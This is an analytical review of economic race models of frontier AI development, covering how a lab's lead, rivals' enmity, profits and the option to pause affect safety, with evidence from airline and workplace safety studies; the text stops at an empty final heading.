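### Whose lead counts

A lab has a different lead over each competitor, and which one matters depends on what the lab is afraid of.

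If a lab fears losing customers, the competitor that matters is the nearest company with a comparable product, which is usually very close in capability. In late October, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 3 points of one another, a gap of about two and a half months. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level.

Delaying a model to prevent misuse protects people only until another developer offers the same ability without effective safeguards. That could be a careless closed lab or the best open-weight developer, which Mantell and Stewart put six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. A release by a closed rival may not end the protection. If OpenAI released an equally skilled hacking model behind a filter that worked, Anthropic would lose sales by waiting, but its delay would still keep an unfiltered model away from criminals.

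Governments mostly care about the lead over a rival country. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American lead over China at about seven months and attributes it to a tenfold advantage in computing power. The comparison with Kimi K3 gave 4.4 months, but it used only one model and a general index. Transformer argues that even a lead this short gives the American government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities.

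No single company can use that national lead to wait on its own. If Anthropic halts alone, OpenAI may pass it within weeks, while the US lead over China hardly changes. Greenblatt's plan for a company relying on its own lead assumed two to nine months, more than either Anthropic or OpenAI had on the public index in mid-November. If all the American labs stopped together, their nearest competitor still developing models would be Chinese, and they would have a lead of roughly four to seven months.

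## Race models in which safety is chosen once

How much of its lead a lab can use for safety depends on how its nearest rival would respond. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked this out for a race in which each team chooses its precautions once and can't change them later. Most later models of AI races build on theirs or challenge it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

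Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the others stop. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

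A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse it is to lose than to win. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Since success has probability s, the winner's expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

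Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 1 is just large enough to offset the disadvantage of complete safety. The model has no unit of time, but if complete safety took six months of extra work, as in Bostrom's example of the careful team, a lead of 0.5 would correspond to roughly three months.

### Why a narrow lead makes the leader careless

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only if

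s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ ÷ e)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same rule. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. With the same lead, an enmity of 0.5 lowers the risk to 40%, and an enmity of 0.3 or less lets the leader be completely safe. On the six-month calendar, the leader needs a lead of six months multiplied by the enmity to be completely safe.

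In this model, two teams in an exact tie therefore take no precautions at all, unless nobody minds losing. A lead of at least e is enough for complete safety, because a team that is sure to win gains nothing from recklessness. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of competition between states, gives lead and hostility similar roles. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

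Adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, so the best of n teams is ahead of the second by μ ÷ (n + 1) on average. If μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. With an enmity of 1, the expected risk of disaster is 42% for two teams and 67% for five. (The risk with two teams is higher than 1 minus the average lead because any lead beyond 1 adds no further safety.) The probability that the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe falls from 25% with two teams to 3% with five.

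A higher μ makes every version of the race safer, because skill varies more between teams and a team therefore gains less by skimping on precautions.

### What teams know about each other

Real labs know much less about their rivals than the teams in that calculation. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these risks:

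| Expected risk of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Teams know only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Teams know nobody's, including their own | 0% | 60% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team then can't tell whether the race is close, and cutting corners might only spoil a race it would have won anyway. The danger rises even if teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then know they are weak and take more risks.

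However, if enmity (e) and μ are both low, teams that know every team's strength can be safer than teams that know only their own. For two teams with e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when they know every team's strength and 78% when they know only their own.

More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only a weak team takes risks here, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. This may matter for AI labs, whose position is closest to this case.

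Armstrong's race is extremely decisive because the team with the slightest edge always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which the better performer is only more likely to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small advantage is worth more. Revealing capabilities can reduce or increase the risk, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who discover that they are close cut corners. When luck plays a larger part in who wins, the first effect tends to be stronger, and openness about capabilities makes the race safer on average. Even then, openness could still lead two labs as close as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November to cut corners.

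### Where profit comes in

Armstrong's model leaves out cash, so no team can run out of money. Birch, the hypothetical lab with a rich parent company and no lead, takes no precautions in the model. Cedar, which has a nine-month lead but only ten weeks of money, can be completely safe.

Profit enters only through e. If W, L and D are what winning, losing and a disaster are worth to a firm in dollars, then

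e = (W − L) ÷ (W − D)

Suppose winning is worth $500 billion, losing leaves a business worth $100 billion, and a disaster leaves nothing. Enmity, e, is then 0.8. If the firm also has $300 billion in cash that it would keep whatever happened, e stays at 0.8, because the cash cancels out as it did for the lab that cared only about expected profit. But if a disaster would destroy the cash as well, e falls to 0.5. A more profitable second place would lower e even more, to 0.2 if the loser kept a business worth $400 billion and the firm had no cash.

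The inequality that sets the leader's safety describes the follower's choice. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if enmity differed between teams, only the follower's would affect the leader's safety. More money for the leader would therefore not change its safety, but more money for the follower might make the leader safer, because a follower with a lot to lose is less tempted to take reckless risks to win.

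A windfall clause works on the difference between winning and losing. It is a pledge by AI developers to give a share of any extremely large future profits to good causes, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to Armstrong's model. The winner keeps less, while the losers get something they value, since they also care to some degree about the causes that receive the money. Let τ be the share that firms pledge, and v the value that a firm puts on a donated dollar, compared with a dollar of the winner's profit. The clause then reduces enmity from e to

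e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ + τv)

A leader with a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1 faces a 50% risk of disaster. If firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents and pledge 62.5% of the windfall, enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though it gives away most of the windfall, because it no longer risks a disaster that would leave it with nothing.

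Bova and colleagues found that when firms know each other's capabilities, the best pledge for the winner is often the smallest one that guarantees complete safety. The winner can therefore prefer a pledge that makes the race safer, even though it leaves them with less money. Enforcement is a weakness, because a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to disrupt any court case about its pledge. Firms also need a reason to sign, and Bova and colleagues suggest making the pledge binding only once every competitor has joined.

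### Money that buys safety directly

In Armstrong's model, safety slows a team down but doesn't cost it money. In other economists' models, firms pay for both speed and safety from the same limited budget, which is closer to the idea of profit slack.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the resulting AGI is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI unless there are more than a critical number of them, in which case they expect it to do them more harm than good but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit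 a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, slack can make AGI safer only when the number of competitors is below the same critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but with few competitors they can also lower the risk, because firms spend part of the money on safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study the price of computing power. Developers in their model divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. Safety may become harder to achieve as performance improves, and a parameter θ measures how much harder. Suppose both kinds of work have square-root returns, so that four times the computing power doubles the result. A developer that doubles its spending on both then gets 41% more performance. Its odds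 of avoiding a disaster fall by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. With identical developers and these returns, cheaper chips for everyone make AI safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1, but nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

Subsidizing a single developer can have a very different effect from a price cut for all. A small subsidy may increase the risk of a disaster, but a large enough one can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other developers can no longer compete and the subsidized one can focus on safety. The large subsidy reduces risk by first creating a lead, so the result doesn't show that money can replace a lead.

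Jensen and colleagues also found that, when safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the weaker developer can bring the two developers closer together and make both cut corners on safety. This supports the claim that close followers reduce safety. The findings give less support to helping whichever lab seems more responsible, because subsidising a developer usually reduces the risk if it is much more concerned about safety than its competitors, but often increases the risk if it is only somewhat more concerned.

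### More than one dangerous system

Armstrong's race has one winner, and the other teams stop when the winner finishes, but AI labs that lose the lead keep selling models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that even the first AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage over the losers. If coming second is still profitable, e is low and even a small lead gives the leader a lot of room for safety.

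But if the losers carry on, their systems can cause disasters too. Consider again a leader that is ahead by 0.3, with an enmity of 0.5. Its safety level is 0.6. The follower that keeps pace with it has a safety level of only 0.3. If the follower released its AI anyway, and the two risks were independent, both systems would be safe with a probability of just 18%. (Teams that expected this would choose differently, so the figure is only an illustration.)

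*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) lets every player finish and compete, and any one of them can cause the catastrophe. The risk depends on the player with the fewest restrictions. Anyone who is more careful than that player loses some chance of winning without making the world safer. All players therefore end up with the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win decides how loose they are. A safety-minded lab with plenty of money would have no reason to hold back alone.

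Polborn finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, the opposite of Armstrong's usual result. In an example where the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. If the contest is ten times as sensitive to differences in power, the risks are 42% and 32%. With more opponents, a player who relaxes the rules slightly is less likely to change who wins, but its own loss from a catastrophe is nearly the same. The result holds only if players value winning no more than they fear a catastrophe, and if they settle on the safest outcome from which nobody wants to deviate. There is always another such outcome, in which everyone is completely reckless.

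Polborn also co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, in which more firms make AGI more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the later paper assumes that firms share a fixed pool of resources and must draw on it for safety. Whether more competitors reduce safety therefore depends on how the race is modeled. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs choose once how much of their computing power goes into making models more capable. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe with three racing labs, and calculates 53% with two and 81% with four. If every added lab brings its own hazard, each lab may put less into research, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

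### Races over many rounds

A lab makes safety decisions repeatedly, and it can see some of what its rivals do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a team can work safely or work k times as fast without precautions. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. The model is evolutionary, meaning that teams tend to copy whichever strategy has done well instead of calculating their best move.

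When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If both of two teams are safe, each can expect half the prize. If both are unsafe, they reach it k times as fast but keep it with a probability of only 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if

p > 1 − 1 ÷ k

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, however, so recklessness spreads more easily than this condition suggests. Safe behaviour spreads only if

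p > 1 − 1 ÷ 3k

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all teams would be better off if they were all safe, but teams copy the unsafe winners. This range is wider with more than two teams, because at least one of them is more likely to be reckless. Below 33%, teams are better off if they are all unsafe. This doesn't justify recklessness in AI, because welfare here means the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public.

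In a long race, teams earn more from their products in each round than they can hope to gain from the distant prize. Safe strategies then do best, unless setbacks are unlikely. In one example with a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe teams dominate when the race is short, but safe teams dominate when it is long. One of the successful strategies starts safe and then copies the opponent's previous move.

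Profit therefore has a role here that it lacks in Armstrong's model. It helps as a regular income that a safe developer can also earn, rather than as a large reserve. AI labs already earn such an income from sales. Whether they behave as if they were in a long race depends on how they compare those sales with the value of being first to build something far more powerful.

When teams can change course during the race, their position in it may also affect their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports such an effect, consistent with the reckless follower in Armstrong's model. Other models, such as Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also let developers slow down or pause along the way.

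### Who bears the harm

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, and they leave out people outside the teams. Both assumptions affect e. If losing the race and causing a disaster would each bankrupt a firm, its owners see no difference between them, and e is 1. If its managers expect a disaster to kill them along with everyone else, they may value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10. Then e is only 0.09, and a tiny lead is enough for complete safety. So what a follower's managers believe about the danger can matter as much as how far behind they are.

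*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, where a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. In another case, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to win. This can't happen in Armstrong's public race, where the leader can adjust its safety finely enough to stay just ahead. Roussel and colleagues allow only an all-or-nothing choice, so a careful leader may have to give up its lead.

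Developers share the harm from each other's systems, but each may count only its own part. Gan separates the effect of this from the effect of competing for the prize. In the example with three labs and a 75% risk, each lab counts a third of the danger that its own speed adds. If each counted all of it but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. If speed no longer helped a lab win the prize, but each lab still counted only a third of the danger, the risk would fall to 12%. A common speed limit that maximised the labs' joint payoff would reduce it to 6%. These figures depend on Gan's assumed scenario, and even the common limit is set without counting harm to people outside the three labs.

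## Race models in which the leader can pause

In Armstrong's race model, a team fixes its precautions at the start. Real labs can pause, watch what a rival does and start again, so a leader's choice also depends on what it expects the rival to do during the pause.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and the firms can't speed it up.

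A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard may grow as the firm moves further ahead of safety. If the firm pauses while above the threshold, its existing model stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1, a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year, and the threshold rises by g = 0.5 units a year. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both "pace", advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by only 10% a year, but there is no risk.

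With a discount rate r of 25%, a profit that grows by 10% a year is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10), or 6.7 times its current annual level. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, racing is worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.20 + h). The two are equal when h is 0.1, which means a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. In general, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Fudenberg and Koh need this condition to construct their pacing strategy. When the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, they replace h with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

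A second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what. Such a leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth by pacing, or 15 points a year in the example, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The two cutoffs produce three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.10 | Racing, but not lasting pacing by level firms |
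| Between the cutoffs | 0.10 to 0.15 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

(In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.)

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too, even though pacing together is worth more. At a hazard of 0.12, pacing together is worth 6.7 times current profit, and racing together is worth 5.9 times. If both firms race for five years at that hazard, the probability of disaster is 45%.

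These values are multiples of current profit, so a firm that earns $10 billion a year has the same cutoffs as one that earns $1 billion. The cutoffs do depend on how steeply profit rises with capability. If α were 0.2, they would fall to 0.05 and 0.10, so firms find it easier to slow down in a market where a better model earns little extra. Faster safety research also lowers them. With g at 0.8 and α at 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.04 and 0.06, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

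### When the leader stops

In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival reaches its level. If the threshold gets there first, the leader advances with it while the rival closes the remaining gap. If the rival gets there first, both firms wait for the threshold. After that, both advance with the threshold.

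The chosen distance can be zero. With a constant hazard, the leader either stops at once or never stops, because the full danger begins as soon as it crosses the threshold. If the hazard starts near zero and rises gradually, the leader may do better to race a little further before stopping.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 0.12, two tied firms would rather race than pause if they are more than 0.3 units above the threshold, because safety would take more than seven months to catch up with them. During that time their profits would not grow and the danger would continue.

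A longer lead never makes the leader more willing to stop, and it can make it less willing. Suppose the hazard is 0.12 and the leader is exactly at the threshold, with a lead equal to six months of racing. If it starts to pace, the rival draws level after a year:

- If the rival then paces too, the leader's choice is worth 6.4 times its current profit, more than the 5.9 it would get from racing.
- If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the choice is worth only 5.7.

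With a lead of two years, the rival would need four years to draw level. Pacing is then worth only 5.7 even if the rival eventually joins in, so the leader races. The two options break even at a lead of about 19 months. (Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces however far ahead it is.)

This is almost the reverse of Armstrong's race, in which a distant follower accepts defeat and the leader can use its lead for safety. Here the follower never gives up and slows down only once it has caught up, so a leader with a longer lead loses ground for longer. The break-even figure depends on invented growth rates, but it is far longer than the few months between the leading labs.

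### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. Each firm paces until it sees that its rival has stopped pacing, then races forever. A firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, so a longer hidden period makes cheating more attractive.

In the worked example, pacing can survive a delay of up to 3.2 years if the hazard is 0.12, but only eight months if the hazard is 0.105. Pacing can't survive any delay if the hazard is below 0.1, and can survive a delay of any length if the hazard is above 0.15. Two firms may therefore both gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress.

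The calculation assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the lab deploys it. An internal model that helps to build its successor, or that could escape, doesn't fit this assumption.

### How many months the race takes away

Gan models three labs with a 75% risk of catastrophe and uses dates to measure the harm from racing. The model covers the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab keeps the research share it chose at the start, so it can go slowly but can't pause and resume.

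The racing labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and takeoff lasts 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen takeoff to 69 months, with a risk of about 6%. In the main case, the rule leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, but progress continues because the labs' stock of chips doubles every six months. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk under a common rule would be 4.1%.

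Going slowly gives safety knowledge time to accumulate. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the hazard of every later model by almost two thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months with each dangerous model, so an extra month helps only if the added safety knowledge reduces risk by more than the longer exposure increases it.

Gan then asks how much an extra month must reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff) before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the answer is r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%. A racing lab requires

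N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and π is the commercial prize's share of the whole industry's final value. κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win that prize. With three labs, a π of 0.5 and a κ of 0.075, the result is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

The first term combines ordinary discounting (0.25%) with the hazard externality (0.5%), which arises because a lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. The second term is the contest for the prize. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

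The contest and the externality reinforce each other, so how much each contributes to the gap between the racing risk and the common-rule risk depends on which one Gan removes first. Ending the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is removed first, but 39% if the externality is removed first. The average is 65%. If the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

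Adding labs to the race makes them all move faster. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into research and take nearly 28 months. Four would put in 95%, all but the share reserved for safety, and finish in under 15 months.

### What Gan had to assume

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the doubling time for computing power, the size of the prize and the racing speed. For the racing speed, Gan assumed that competing labs put half of their computing power into research, then worked out how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. The model therefore can't test whether competition causes labs to race that fast.

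For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed. A shorter takeoff packs the same total danger into less time, and a lab can reduce its exposure by hurrying through. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 in that case, the labs race even faster, so the lack of a matching strength does not mean that the labs would go slowly in a short takeoff.

The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but a reader who accepts them for Gan's scenario can't use the decomposition.

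### One careful lab among three

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share on its own, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Most of the improvement comes from the careful lab's own models, since Gan's formulas would give a risk of 61% even if the rivals had not slowed at all.

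The careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because it is more likely to survive and keep the rest of its business. The model probably understates this loss, because it assumes that a company arriving four years late keeps all of its ordinary business, when real customers might have left by then.

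Rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. When three labs are level and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that business.

More safety work can also make labs race faster. If all three labs had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety, they would put the rest into research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4.1% under a shared speed rule with the same safety work. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

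### Waiting in order to learn

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises regardless of what the firms do. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper about rival states, each player must instead learn to use a technology safely. There are three levels of knowledge, and at the top level the technology is safe and always works. A player can wait, which gives it some chance of moving up a level each round, or it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands better.

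A disaster lowers each player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, the enmity, which is below 1. Suppose a weaker, well-understood version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 12% chance of ending the race, whether by victory or disaster. Everyone can then be content to wait for the safe version if 12% of e is no more than twice the 1% risk, so e can be at most one sixth.

With somewhat more enmity, a lead can make the race safer, because a weak laggard holds back and the leader may wait too. The danger is greatest when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to gamble on. The laggard then deploys a version it barely understands, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A tie would be safer than a gap, because the laggard could get the same performance from a version it understood better.

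Partial improvements in safety can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the most powerful version available carries some risk of disaster each time a player deploys it. If that risk is above about 20%, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys anything while there is a gap between them. If it is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore start a dangerous race.

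The leader's willingness to wait again depends on what would happen if the laggard caught up. If the leader expects both players to be careful once they are level, it has less to lose by waiting.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest result. Two players, which Tan mostly thinks of as the United States and China, decide when to deploy AGI. The longer they work on safety, the higher the probability π that it is safe. (This π has nothing to do with Gan's.) A safe AGI is worth V, and an unsafe one costs each player D. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

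first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first if the upper line is larger. The disaster term is the same in both lines and cancels, so the condition is V > I ÷ π. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the upper line is above zero, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

Suppose that deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player $2 trillion. Each player will deploy first if AGI is worth more than $125 billion, although it expects to lose money unless AGI is worth more than $625 billion. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. If the disaster costs twice as much, the upper limit rises to $1,125 billion but the lower one stays at $125 billion, so the region grows without any player becoming more willing to wait.

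A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, going first seems to save it 5% of $2 trillion. That equals the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy an AGI of any value above zero. Tan proposes making the first player liable for an unsafe deployment, or having the players share the prize. In this example, the second player would have to receive about 44% of the prize for the first to have reason to wait as long as is best for the two combined.

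The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at that same moment, with the same chance of disaster. Waiting then can't reduce the risk. If the rival would also wait, both could continue safety research, π would rise, and D would matter again. Tan's defence is that the model describes a race already under way, where each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. That seems to fit two hostile states in the last weeks before AGI better than it fits companies that can watch each other's products for years.

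Tan allows one exception. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore it and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. The same monitoring becomes dangerous near the end of the race, because a rival that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first.

### A leader acting alone

The four models differ in how much danger a leader removes when it waits and its rival doesn't:

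| Model | Danger removed by waiting alone | Effect of a longer lead |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | All of it if the leader stays at the threshold, until the rival passes | None, or less willingness to pause |
| Gan | About a third of the cumulative hazard, plus a little if rivals slow | Not covered, since labs start level |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | The leader's own risk, but not the laggard's | Safer if the laggard gives up, more dangerous if it gambles |
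| Tan | None if the rival deploys at once | More time for safety, if the leader can verify the lead |

The first column depends on which AI systems are dangerous in each model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable system is dangerous, and the leader controls it. In Gan's, every lab's systems can cause the catastrophe. A lab worried about dangers that only the newest systems pose is closer to the first case, and it can reduce the risk a lot by pausing alone, for as long as it stays ahead. If older and weaker systems are dangerous too, its pause leaves most of the risk in place.

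The second column only partly supports the claim that a lab needs a lead in order to wait. The leader in Tan's model does need one, but the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can be willing to pause with a very small lead if the danger is high enough or the rival will slow down once it draws level.

None of the models can show whether profit slack is necessary, because no player in them can run out of money. Gan leaves out revenue during the takeoff, and in Tan's comparison a cash reserve cancels out, as the disaster does. Pausing could be the best strategy in any of these models for Cedar, the hypothetical lab with ten weeks of cash, even if Cedar would go bankrupt before the pause ended.

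## Evidence from other industries on profit, rivalry and safety

Evidence on profit slack has to come from real companies rather than race models. Economists have studied whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year, and whether rivalry makes inspectors and scientists less careful. These fields have decades of records from many firms, which nobody has for AI labs.

### When money is short

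*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in one year predicted its accidents in the next, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Rose used a Poisson model, the usual choice for counting rare events, and controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide conditions each year.

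A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is only marginally significant, but the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. That counts against the explanation that profit and safety are linked only because some airlines have good managers who deliver both.

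The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. Airlines had only about 1.3 accidents each per year, too few to settle the matter, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. Among 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at the largest ones. However, airlines report some incidents themselves, so a careful airline can have a worse record than a careless one.

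Earlier studies of the big airlines found little connection between finances and accidents, but their data included few accidents. In a 1989 paper that Rose cites, William Evans studied 105 airlines and got an estimate almost the same as Rose's but less precise.

A later study by Madsen, a researcher at BYU, a university in Utah, covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a BYU news release, it found that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their profit goal. Each 10% deviation from the goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. A plausible reason is that managers are most tempted to make small savings on safety when these could decide whether the airline meets its goal, though Madsen doubts that they make this trade consciously. Rose's estimate implies that the airlines doing worst should be the most dangerous, which Madsen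 did not find. But the two used different measures, and an airline with a thin margin can still be close to its own goal.

Similar evidence exists for ordinary workplaces. US workers suffer more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, which cost an estimated $250 billion, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2016). *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched the government's annual injury survey with companies' finances. Injury rates rose with a firm's debt. They also rose after a firm lost cash and fell after it gained cash. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared each workplace with itself over time and looked for changes in cash that the firm's safety record could not plausibly have caused. Those changes affected injury rates more in firms with more debt.

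Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value drops substantially as injuries rise. Firms therefore probably cut safety because they couldn't find the money, not because it was a good way to save. The main weakness is that employers supply the injury figures, and a struggling firm may keep worse records. Most workplace injuries are also everyday ones such as falls and strains, so the results are weak evidence about rare disasters.

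Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a set multiple of earnings. When a firm breaks one, its lenders gain more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links such violations to worse safety for ordinary employees and attributes this to the cost-cutting that lenders demand. Some of what managers cut seems to be safety, although Michael Jensen had welcomed debt because it leaves them less cash to waste. Firms that break covenants are often in trouble already, so the lenders' effect is hard to isolate.

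### When customers can go elsewhere

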